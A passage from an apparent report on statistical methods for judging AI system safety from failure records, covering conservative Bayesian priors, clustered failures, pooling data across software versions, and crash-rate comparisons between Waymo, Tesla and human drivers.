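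- The rate meets an engineering goal, ε, with probability θ. The goal is stricter than p.
- The rate is certainly no lower than some tiny value, p_l, because even perfect software can't prevent every tyre or engine failure.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst prior puts all its probability on just two rates. It gives probability θ to x₁, a rate that meets the goal, and 1 − θ to x₃, a rate at or just above p. After k failures in n miles, the analyst can claim at least this much confidence that the rate is no higher than p:

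θ × L(x₁) / [θ × L(x₁) + (1 − θ) × L(x₃)]

where L(x) = x^k × (1 − x)^(n − k) measures how well a rate of x fits the observed record.

If there are no failures, x₁ equals ε and x₃ is practically equal to p. The worst case is thus a choice between a car that only just meets the goal and one that only just fails the claim, because these two are the hardest to tell apart. Each clean mile favours the safer car slightly, so the odds in favour of the claim after n miles are approximately

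θ / (1 − θ) × e^((p − ε) × n)

For 95% confidence, these odds must reach 19 to 1. Zhao and colleagues set p to RAND's human death rate, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, and ε to a hundredth of that. With 90% prior confidence that the goal had been met, the starting odds are 9 to 1, and the car needs 69 million miles without a death:

n = (ln 19 − ln 9) / (p − ε) = 0.747 / (1.079 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million

With only 10% prior confidence, it needs 476 million. RAND's method requires 275 million whatever the analyst believed beforehand.

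A prior that seems pessimistic can make the conclusion more optimistic. Suppose an analyst is 90% confident that a car is safe and assigns the other 10% to the possibility that it causes a death every 1,000 miles. After 20,000 miles without a death, that possibility is practically ruled out, and the analyst is almost certain that the car is safe. It would take far more miles to rule out a car slightly worse than a human driver. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that naive attempts at caution can produce overconfidence, and that the most cautious prior depends on which safety measure the analyst reports.

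### How much the prior confidence contributes

CBI keeps unjustified details of the prior from influencing the result, but the result still depends heavily on θ. The formula above gives these distances for the same claim. Zhao and colleagues published the results for 10% and 90%.

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than people | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
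|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

An analyst who starts with 95% confidence doesn't need to test the car at all. Raising this starting confidence, θ, from 80% to 90% reduces the required driving by 75 million miles, so a company has a strong incentive to argue for the higher figure.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest basing θ on what share of similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to have no safety faults after long use. Simulated driving without failures could then raise θ. This approach suits simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings a car to a stop, because engineers can verify them by conventional methods. It is harder to justify for a car's machine-learning parts, whose design engineers can't yet prove correct, and harder still for a general-purpose AI agent. An analyst without a relevant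 track record should report results for several values of θ.

The method also can't support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, no matter how long the test runs. The analyst has stated no belief about how far below the goal the failure rate might be, so in the worst case the car's rate equals the goal.

Under the same assumptions, with p_l set to 10⁻¹⁵ as in the paper, one death would raise the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The worst prior now places the safe car at p_l, where a death would be almost impossible, so observing one is strong evidence against the car being that safe. The result therefore depends on p_l, the analyst's guess about the best achievable safety, which had no effect when there were no failures. With p_l at 10⁻¹² instead, the requirement would be about 920 million miles.

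Less demanding targets require less testing. Zhao and colleagues also consider vehicles that inspect offshore rigs, where the goal is one failure per 10,000 miles and the claim to be tested is at most one per 1,000. With 90% prior confidence, the formula requires about 830 failure-free miles, compared with about 3,000 under the rule of three. The same calculation works for an AI agent if tasks replace miles.

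### When failures come in clusters

The rule of three and the gamma–Poisson model assume that each mile or task is an independent trial, but failures often cluster. Bad weather can cause a car to make several mistakes in a row, and one error can corrupt a program's internal state and cause more errors.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends CBI to runs whose outcomes may be correlated. The model adds a second unknown, Λ, the probability that a run fails if the previous run failed. If runs are independent, Λ equals the ordinary failure probability. If Λ is higher, failures tend to follow one another. The average cluster of consecutive failures contains 1 / (1 − Λ) failures.

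Clustering makes clean records less informative. Suppose an agent fails three times per million tasks on average. If its failures are independent, it has a 5% chance of completing a million tasks without one. If Λ is 0.9, the same failures come in clusters of ten on average, so there are only 0.3 clusters per million tasks, and the chance of a clean record rises to 74%. The upper limit becomes

3 / (E × (1 − Λ))

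or 30 failures per million tasks instead of 3.

The coding-agent sessions described earlier provide a real example of milder clustering. The chance of a failure was 52% after a session with one and 34% otherwise. The correlation between neighbouring sessions is the difference, 0.18, and a standard correction for such data multiplies the variance of the average by

(1 + 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) ≈ 1.44

The 20,574 sessions therefore carry about as much information as 14,300 independent ones. The correction accounts only for links between successive sessions. If one model update affected every project at once, the sample would carry much less information.

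Salako and Zhao reach a surprising conclusion: if an analyst starts with too little confidence in a system, a long enough run of successful tests can eventually reduce it. A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates how this happens. Before testing, the analyst considers three possibilities:

- The system meets its goal of one failure per million runs, and the runs are independent (90% probability).
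- The system fails once per 10,000 runs, and the runs are independent (9%).
- The system has the same failure probability of 1 in 10,000, but the test repeats nearly identical conditions, so every run has the same result as the first (1%).

| Runs without a failure | Confidence that the system meets its goal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 50,000 | 99% |
| 1 million | 97% |
| 5 million | 38% |

The first 50,000 runs without a failure almost eliminate the second possibility, and confidence rises. But a system that fails once per million runs should fail about five times in 5 million. Seeing no failures in that many runs has less than a 1% chance under the first possibility and is nearly certain under the third, so the analyst increasingly suspects the test.

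One isolated failure among the 5 million runs would rule out the third possibility and raise confidence to almost 100%. Salako and Zhao likewise find that a record with some failures can justify more confidence than a record with none.

The fall in confidence depends on the worst-case assumption that a good system only just meets its goal. If the first possibility were one failure per billion runs, 5 million clean runs would be unsurprising, and confidence would stay at about 99%. The practical response to an unexpectedly clean record is to vary the test conditions, since more runs of the same test wouldn't distinguish a good system from a repetitive test. Salako and Zhao also find cases in which assuming independence does no harm.

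### New software versions

Companies update AI systems long before each version has enough exposure to detect rare failures. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles without a serious crash, split equally among five software versions. If the versions are equally safe, the upper limit on the crash rate is 0.03 serious crashes per million miles. If the analyst counts only the newest version's 20 million miles, the limit rises to 0.15.

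Zhao, Salako and colleagues give one argument for counting all the miles. If a simple safety subsystem catches most dangerous errors and doesn't change, the car's overall failure rate may stay roughly constant while its machine-learning software evolves. They call this a first approximation, because new software can make new kinds of errors that the subsystem is worse at catching. The argument also doesn't apply after a major redesign or a move to another country.

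For those cases, Zhao and colleagues use a single prior that covers the failure rates before and after the change. The analyst states how confident they are that the change didn't make the system worse. Together with their confidence in the old version, this gives a minimum confidence in the new one. Suppose the analyst is 95% confident that the old version met the required limit, and 90% confident that the new version is no worse. The probability that at least one of these beliefs is wrong is at most 5% + 10% = 15%, so the new version meets the limit with at least 85% probability. More miles with the old version could raise this minimum to at most 90%. To raise it further, the analyst needs evidence about the new version or a better reason to think it is no worse.

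### Borrowing data from similar systems

Insurers have long faced a similar problem with new customers who have made few claims. Their solution, called *credibility theory*, is to combine a customer's own record with the average for similar customers. The weight on the customer's own record is

E / (E + K)

This has the same form as the weight in the gamma–Poisson model, but K comes from data on the whole group instead of from one analyst's judgement. For failure counts, K is the group's average failure rate divided by the variance of the true rates within the group. If the members' true rates differ greatly, K is small and each member's record gets more weight.

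Suppose earlier versions of a robotaxi's software averaged 6 crashes per million miles, and a new version has 20 crashes in its first 2 million miles, or 10 per million.

| Typical difference between versions (standard deviation) | K | Weight on the new version's record | Estimated crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 per million miles | 10 million miles | 17% | 6.7 |
| 3 per million miles | 0.67 million miles | 75% | 9.0 |

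If past versions had similar failure rates, the pooled estimate attributes most of the new version's bad record to chance. This is reasonable for a routine update, but would be a dangerous mistake if the new version had a serious fault unlike any before it. An analyst should therefore report the new version's own failure rate next to the pooled estimate.

Jang's insurance paper applies this approach to the 648 Waymo crashes discussed earlier. The model estimates a separate effect for each city, each software version and each combination of the two, so it can account for software that works well in Phoenix but poorly in San Francisco, for example. For whole cities, the weights on their own records ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, so every city's estimate depended more on the shared information, even though each city had at least 74 crashes. This partial pooling predicted crashes much better than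 treating each city separately.

Jang also tried to determine which places are most alike. Downtown Phoenix may have more in common with downtown Austin than with its own suburbs, so a model that borrows data only from nearby places would borrow from the wrong ones. Jang trained a neural network on features such as junctions, population density and past crashes in 5,239 small map areas across seven cities. The model then borrowed more from places the network rated as similar. The crash data covered only four cities, too few for Jang to show that this worked better than simpler pooling. Jang estimated that showing this would take about twelve cities.

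Four cities are also too few to establish how much crash rates vary between cities, which determines K, so the prior has to supply much of that information. Jang first used a common default prior for this variation, but the predicted range for a new city spanned several orders of magnitude. Jang then got narrower ranges from the same crash data by using a prior that assumed less variation.

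## Comparing AI with human performance

An analyst needs a human benchmark, the failure rate of people doing the same task, to tell whether an AI system is safer than people. The two rates must use the same definition of failure and come from equally complete records. For driving, they must also cover similar roads, places, times and vehicles, and the benchmark must include a suitable group of drivers. A mismatch in any of these can look like a difference in safety.

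The definition of a crash can change the human rate more than twentyfold. A study of ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, which the robotaxi company Cruise used as its benchmark, found one crash per 15,414 miles, or 65 per million. The rate of police-reported crashes in the San Francisco region, excluding freeways, is about 2.4 per million miles. A robotaxi with 20 crashes of any kind per million miles would have about a third of the first rate but eight times the second. Unreported minor crashes probably explain much of the gap, although Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, suspect that the ride-hail study counted some crashes twice.

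Chen and Shladover compared automated cars with Uber drivers on San Francisco's streets, again excluding freeways, so the location and type of driving matched more closely than in most comparisons. Supervised automated cars crashed about as often per mile as the Uber drivers, Waymo's driverless cars less often, and Cruise's more often. But the Uber data came from 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and the driverless data from 2022 and 2023. Chen and Shladover also thought their samples were too small to settle whether the automated cars were safer.

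The comparison also depends on which human drivers are included. Goodall (2021) points out in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* that national crash rates include drunk and distracted driving. If drunk drivers covered 2% of all miles and crashed ten times as often per mile as sober drivers, the average rate would be 1.18 times the sober rate (0.98 + 0.02 × 10). A car that matched the average would then crash 18% more often per mile than a sober driver. The average is the better benchmark for estimating what happens if robotaxis replace ordinary traffic, and the sober rate is better for a careful driver deciding whether to ride in one.

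### The road-mix trap

Suppose that human drivers and an automated system both have one crash per million miles on highways and four per million miles in cities. The automated system drives 90% of its miles on highways, while people drive 50% of theirs there.

| | System | People |
|---|---|---|
| Share of miles on highways | 90% | 50% |
| Crashes per million highway miles | 1 | 1 |
| Crashes per million city miles | 4 | 4 |
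| Crashes per million miles overall | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The system looks 48% safer than people (1.3 / 2.5 = 0.52), although it is exactly as safe as they are on each kind of road. Standardisation corrects for the difference in where they drive. Applying the system's two rates to the human mix of roads gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5, the same as the human rate. A different mix can also make a system look less safe than it is. A robotaxi with the same rates that drove only in cities would have 4 crashes per million miles and look 60% worse than people.

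### IIHS's study of Waymo

The most careful independent comparison avoids this trap by leaving out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars didn't operate at the time. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS, compared those cars with human drivers in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 64 crashes in 50.0 million miles, and people had 901,525 in about 222 billion:

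64 / 49.957 = 1.28 per million miles

901,525 / 221,992 = 4.06 per million miles

Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75% (a rate ratio of 0.25 to 0.40).

Most of the work went into the 64. The human figure covers crashes in police records, while the SGO then made companies report almost any contact. Teoh and colleagues narrowed the SGO data in four steps:

1. They removed duplicates, which reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents.
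2. They excluded incidents off public roads, incidents that weren't really crashes, those in which a person was driving, and two with no usable description. That left 736.
3. They judged which of these a person would have reported to the police, and kept 159.
4. They kept the 64 that involved driverless Waymo cars, because other companies don't publish enough mileage to calculate a rate.

For the third step, the researchers read each company's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to police, ignoring the costly sensors and the company name on the car. They always counted a crash if an airbag deployed, but usually didn't if somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases together.

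This judgement has a large effect on the result. Of the 372 driverless Waymo crashes that reached the third step, the researchers classified 25 as reportable, 39 as "maybe" and 308 as not reportable. They counted the "maybe" cases against Waymo. Excluding those cases would put Waymo's rate 88% below the human one, while counting all 372 crashes would put it at 7.4 per million miles, or 83% above. But Waymo would need about 203 reportable crashes to match the human rate, which means the researchers would have had to misjudge 139 of the 308 (45%).

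Teoh and colleagues also checked their judgements against signs of police involvement in the SGO data, such as a police investigation. These appeared in 68% of the crashes they had called reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest. They infer that their method probably overstates how many of these crashes people would report. The totals give less support for that, since the percentages imply about 180 crashes with some police involvement across all companies, slightly more than the 159 they kept. However, police may attend a minor crash because it involves a robotaxi.

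### Austin and the other cities

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.56 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

Austin is the only city where Waymo did worse than human drivers, but its rate there is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. Two crashes in that distance are consistent with any rate from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles. If Waymo's true rate in Austin equaled its overall rate of 1.28 per million miles, it would have had a 16% chance of at least two crashes.

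The overall 68% reduction is also slightly skewed because Phoenix accounted for 56% of Waymo's miles but only 43% of the human miles. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's miles in each city and year changes the reduction only to 69%. A doubtful figure for Phoenix has a slightly larger effect. Recorded human mileage there fell by 18% in 2024 while crashes barely changed, which raised the human rate from 4.56 to 5.55. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error or a change in the state's reporting. Replacing Phoenix's 2024 rate with its 2023 rate would lower the overall reduction to 65%.

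Other mismatches are harder to correct. The human data for San Francisco include Oakland and other places where Waymo didn't drive, and they cover all vehicles at all times of day. Arizona's threshold for reporting property damage was $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas. The study also provides no evidence about Cruise's crash rate or Waymo's crash rate on freeways.

Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower than the human rate, partly because some of its cars were empty. A known or possible injury occurred in 15 of the 33 crashes with an occupied Waymo car and in 6 of the 31 with an empty one. If the share had been as high for empty cars as for occupied ones, Waymo would have had about 29 such crashes instead of 21, and its rate of known or possible injury crashes would have been 66% below the human rate instead of 75%.

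The mileage can also be used to check whether abrupt braking by Waymo's cars leads to more rear-end crashes, which could distort ratios of crash types. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 0.26 times per million miles, 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars. The uncertainty interval just includes equal rates, but a rate several times the human one is very unlikely for crashes of this severity.

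### Crashes that people don't report

NHTSA estimates that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. The reporting probability r is therefore 0.4 for property-damage crashes and 0.68 for injury crashes, and dividing by r multiplies the human rates by 2.5 and 1.47. Applying both corrections to the human crashes in the IIHS study raises the human rate from 4.06 to about 8.3 crashes per million miles.

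| Waymo crashes | Human crashes | Waymo compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| All 372 | Police-reported | 83% higher |
| All 372 | Police-reported, plus estimated unreported | 10% lower |
| The 64 a person might report | Police-reported | 68% lower |
| The 64 a person might report | Police-reported, plus estimated unreported | 85% lower |

The first row compares nearly complete data on Waymo with incomplete data on people. The last row corrects for this twice, by removing minor crashes from Waymo's count and adding them to the human count, which biases the comparison the other way. The second and third rows each make only one of these corrections. Their results still differ greatly because many of the 372 crashes were contacts so slight that a driver might not mention them even in a survey about unreported crashes. It is therefore uncertain whether Waymo has fewer crashes of every kind,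 but the evidence that it has fewer crashes worth reporting is much stronger.

The SGO's higher reporting thresholds since June 2025 should remove many of the slightest contacts from the data. But IIHS told NHTSA it was unclear whether the new data match police reports.

### Waymo's own analysis

Waymo avoids most of the problem by focusing on injuries and airbag deployments, which are more likely to be reported. Its latest analysis covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026.

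| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The rates count every crash involving contact with a Waymo car, whoever was at fault. Waymo had by then driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its injury-crash rate there was 84% below the benchmark, so the poor result in the IIHS study was probably due to chance.

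Waymo built the benchmark from police records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same cities, leaving out freeways. It then raised the injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

The first adjustment has a modest effect. Without it, the human injury rate would be 2.56 and the reduction 74%. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) cites older estimates that put the share missing from police data at about 24%, counting crashes that people report but police don't log. With that figure, the reduction would be 80%. The airbag comparison has no such correction and also gives 82%.

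Human benchmarks depend heavily on the area they cover. For San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study's is 1.27. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's benchmark falls to 4.56, still 3.6 times the IIHS figure. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because Waymo's benchmark describes busy city streets and IIHS's describes a whole region. Waymo's benchmark is closer to where its cars drive, but it depends on a statistical model of how risk varies within a city. Even against IIHS's lower human rate for all four cities, 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, the Waymo cars' rate of 0.67 would be 55% lower.

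The two analyses are not fully independent, because both use Waymo's crash reports and mileage. If the company had overstated its miles by 10%, both analyses would make its cars look about 10% safer than they are. Freeway driving will need its own benchmark, since comparing freeway miles with human crashes on city streets would again confuse differences between roads with differences between drivers. Waymo's researchers Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) have published separate human crash rates for freeways and surface streets for this purpose.

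Before insurers price automated miles differently from human ones, they need credible data on how often losses occur, how severe they are, what causes them and what repairs cost, according to NAMIC, a trade association of US insurers (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). An insurer's cost per mile is the number of crashes per mile times the average cost of each. If Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers but each cost twice as much, the cost per mile would be 36% lower. If each cost three times as much, the cost per mile would be about the same. Higher costs per crash are plausible because minor impacts can damage a driverless car's expensive sensors, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Some of the 308 crashes that the researchers excluded as too minor to report could also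 have led to costly repairs.

### Tesla's claims for supervised driving

According to Internet Info Agency (2026), Tesla claims one serious crash per 5.5 million miles for cars using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and one per 660,000 miles for human drivers. The ratio is 8.3, but Tesla describes the system as seven times safer. The Full Self-Driving figure measures the system and driver together, as with any Level 2 system.

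Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal challenged such claims in a letter to NHTSA, which the Office of Senator Markey (2026) published on 16 June. It followed a Reuters investigation that found Tesla was exaggerating its safety claims, as Claims Journal (2026) reported. The senators described four problems:

- Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but counted human crashes if a vehicle needed towing, which includes many milder ones.
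- It compared its cars with the average US vehicle, which is much older and has fewer safety features.
- It attributed a crash to the system only if the system was on within five seconds of impact. The SGO's window is 30 seconds.
- Its data arrive automatically from the cars, so a crash that destroys a car's communications equipment may go uncounted.

The airbag threshold could account for much of the claimed advantage. The second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2) recorded about 3,500 US volunteers driving their own cars from 2012 to 2014. After adjustment for age, they had 27 airbag crashes per 100 million miles, or one per 3.7 million. Tesla's ratio falls from 8.3 to 1.5 against that benchmark. The SHRP 2 rate is based on about nine crashes, so chance alone could put the ratio anywhere from 0.65 to 2.7. Waymo's benchmark for human-driven cars on city streets is one airbag deployment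 in the driver's own car per 940,000 miles, which would give a ratio of 5.8. Choosing between these benchmarks requires knowing where people use Tesla's system.

The senators asked NHTSA whether it had checked Tesla's claims or requested the crash data, mileage and definitions behind them. They wanted answers by 6 July and urged the agency to make companies disclose their mileage, road types and the methods behind any safety claim they make publicly.

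### Adjusting Autopilot's crash rate for roads and age

Goodall's 2023 paper shows how much the road mix can matter, using Tesla's earlier reports on Autopilot. It compares cars using Autopilot with Teslas driven manually with active safety features on, from mid-2018 to early 2021. (These are the original figures, from before the change of categories that Goodall examined later.)

A study of 25 Teslas found that 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, compared with 30% of manual miles. Goodall treated these roads as freeways. In the SHRP 2 data, drivers crashed 2.01 times as often per mile off freeways as on them. If Autopilot had no effect on safety, the ratio of the two crash rates would therefore be

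(0.93 + 0.07 × 2.01) / (0.30 + 0.70 × 2.01) = 0.63

Differences in road type alone would make Autopilot look 37% safer. Tesla's figures made it look 43% safer, so road type could explain most of the apparent benefit. Goodall adjusted both crash rates to the national mix of roads, with 28% of miles on freeways, and then adjusted for the drivers' ages.

| Average over 11 quarters | Autopilot crashes per 100 million miles | Manual crashes per 100 million miles | Ratio |
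|---|---|---|---|
| As Tesla reported | 27.6 | 48.7 | 0.57 |
| Adjusted for roads | 44.6 | 49.4 | 0.90 |
| Adjusted for roads and age | about 49 | about 55 | 0.90 |

Tesla owners are mostly middle-aged or older, with very few in the high-risk group under 25. Adjusting their ages to match those of all US drivers raises the crash rates with and without Autopilot by about 11% each. The ratio between the two rates stays at 0.90 because the same owners drive with and without Autopilot. Age would matter in a comparison between Teslas and other cars.

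The remaining 10% advantage would disappear if crashes were 2.33 times as frequent off freeways instead of 2.01. The adjustment could also be too strong, because Goodall took the 2.01 from crashes of at least police-reportable severity, while Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag or other restraint deployed. In the SHRP 2 data, airbag crashes were about as common per mile on freeways (29 per 100 million) as elsewhere (26). Autopilot would be 47% safer if the adjustment used those rates, though those rates again rest on about nine crashes. Better data on how Tesla's crashes divide between freeways and other roads would resolve more of this uncertainty than any refinement of the method.

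Some differences would remain even then. Drivers often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or leave a freeway, when crashes are more likely, and some features don't work in rain or snow.

### The claim that automated cars were 15 to 4,000 times worse

Mismatched comparisons can also make AI look far more dangerous than it is. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) reported that automated cars had 15 to 4,000 times as many accidents per mile as human drivers. It used California's reports from September 2014 to November 2016, which covered 42 accidents in 1.1 million miles, and a human benchmark of 2 accidents per million miles.

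Part of the range comes from how Banerjee and colleagues calculated each company's accidents per mile. They divided the median car's disengagements per mile by the company's disengagements per accident, instead of dividing the company's accidents by its miles. Cars with few miles and many disengagements can push that median far above the rate for the whole fleet.

| Company | Accidents | Miles | Published multiple of the human rate | Multiple from accidents / miles |
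|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 25 | 1,060,200 | 21 | 12 |
| Delphi | 1 | 19,751 | 23 | 25 |
| Nissan | 1 | 5,584 | 15 | 90 |
| GM Cruise | 14 | 10,015 | 4,422 | 699 |

The figure of 15 times also seems to have a misplaced decimal point. Nissan's published accident rate of 0.0003057 per mile is 153 times the human rate of 0.000002.

Even with the division corrected, the automated cars' accident rate still comes out at 12 to 699 times the human rate, because the larger error is in the human benchmark. California required a report of any collision involving an automated car, however slight, on any kind of road, while the human figure covered only crashes on highways and freeways, as Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. More than 80% of the automated cars' accidents happened at a relative speed below 10 mph, and none caused a serious injury.

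A different benchmark reverses the result for Waymo, which drove most of the miles. Its 25 accidents amount to 24 per million miles, 64% below the 65 per million in the ride-hail study, which also counted minor crashes. The 64% isn't reliable either, because the ride-hail figure may be too high and downtown San Francisco is harder to drive in than the suburbs where Waymo did much of its testing. But an earlier study by two of the IIHS researchers, which counted only police-reportable crashes, also put the same programme's rate 64% below the human rate.

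*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) repeated the 15-to-4,000 claim in its review of earlier research. Its own figures for 2015 to 2019 were 15 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 67 for Cruise, compared with about 4.4 for US passenger cars. Song, Chitturi and Noyce warned that this wasn't a true comparison, because safety drivers could intervene in the automated cars. Intervention would make the systems look safer than they were, though counting every slight contact would bias the figures the other way.

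### Suicides expected among chatbot users

For chatbots, the human benchmark is often what would have happened to the same people without the chatbot. The user figures given earlier imply that about 153 million people in the US used ChatGPT each week in December 2025. The US suicide rate is about 14 per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT had no effect at all, the number of suicides expected among its US users would be

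153 million × 14 / 100,000 ≈ 21,400 a year

or about 410 a week. Since these people use ChatGPT every week, most of them would have used it shortly before they died. Some would also have told it how they felt. If one in 20 did, more than 1,000 people a year would leave behind a conversation about suicide, even if the chatbot had made no difference to any of them.

The excess is the number of deaths that occurred minus the number expected without the chatbot. Case reports don't give either number. They start from a death in which a family, lawyer or journalist found a troubling conversation, so they leave out deaths that nobody connected with a chatbot and people who sought help because of a chatbot. Thirty reported cases would be compatible with 1,000 extra deaths a year, with none, or with 1,000 fewer. The fact that 30 is far below 21,400 doesn't show that chatbots are safe either.

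If a chat log shows a chatbot encouraging someone to die or explaining how, investigators can reasonably conclude that it contributed to the harm in that case, but they can't calculate from such cases how often this happens.

Even a complete count of suicides among users might not reveal an excess. Chance would move a yearly total of 21,400 by up to about 290 either way, but uncertainty about the baseline matters much more. If users were younger or healthier than the general population and had a suicide rate 20% lower, the expected number would fall by about 4,300. That uncertainty would hide an effect of several hundred deaths a year.

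A comparison between similar groups of users would be more informative. Suppose a company gave a safer version of its chatbot to 10 million randomly chosen users and kept the old version for another 10 million. About 1,400 suicides would be expected in each group in a year, and a difference of up to about 100 (7%) could be due to chance, so the trial would detect only a large effect. The rate of bad replies is much easier to measure than deaths, but it doesn't show how many people the replies harmed.

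### Giving people and AI the same tasks

When a chatbot or agent does work that people also do, an analyst can give both the same cases. The number of cases is then the exposure for both, and the mix of easy and hard ones is identical. Without this matching, a difference in the mix of cases can look like a difference in performance. Suppose chatbots and staff both get 1% of easy questions and 4% of hard ones wrong. If 90% of the chatbot's questions are easy and only half of the staff's are, the chatbot's overall error rate will be 48% lower.

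Anthropic's test of permission checks in Claude Code, described earlier, is close to a matched comparison because the human testers and auto mode faced the same dangerous commands. Readers can pair the outcomes using the published figures.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Of the 806 cases where only one of the two was right, auto mode was right in 800. But every command in this comparison was dangerous, so a check that blocked everything would have scored perfectly. A full comparison would also count how many safe commands each blocked.

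The certainty of the result also depends on the cases that only the AI or only the humans got wrong. Suppose a company has its staff answer 1,000 questions that its chatbot has already answered. Graders who don't know who wrote each answer find that the chatbot got 30 wrong and the staff got 40 wrong. If 20 of those questions were the same, the chatbot alone failed on 10 and the staff alone failed on 20. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 10% of the time, so this test wouldn't establish that the chatbot is better.

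Records of ordinary work are harder to interpret. In the coding sessions described earlier, code written almost entirely by agents had about four times as many new security flaws per line as code written by people. Programmers chose which work to give the agents and may have given them larger or less familiar jobs, so the difference could reflect those choices as well as the agents' mistakes. Randomly assigning similar jobs to agents and programmers, then scanning the finished code in the same way, would separate the two effects.
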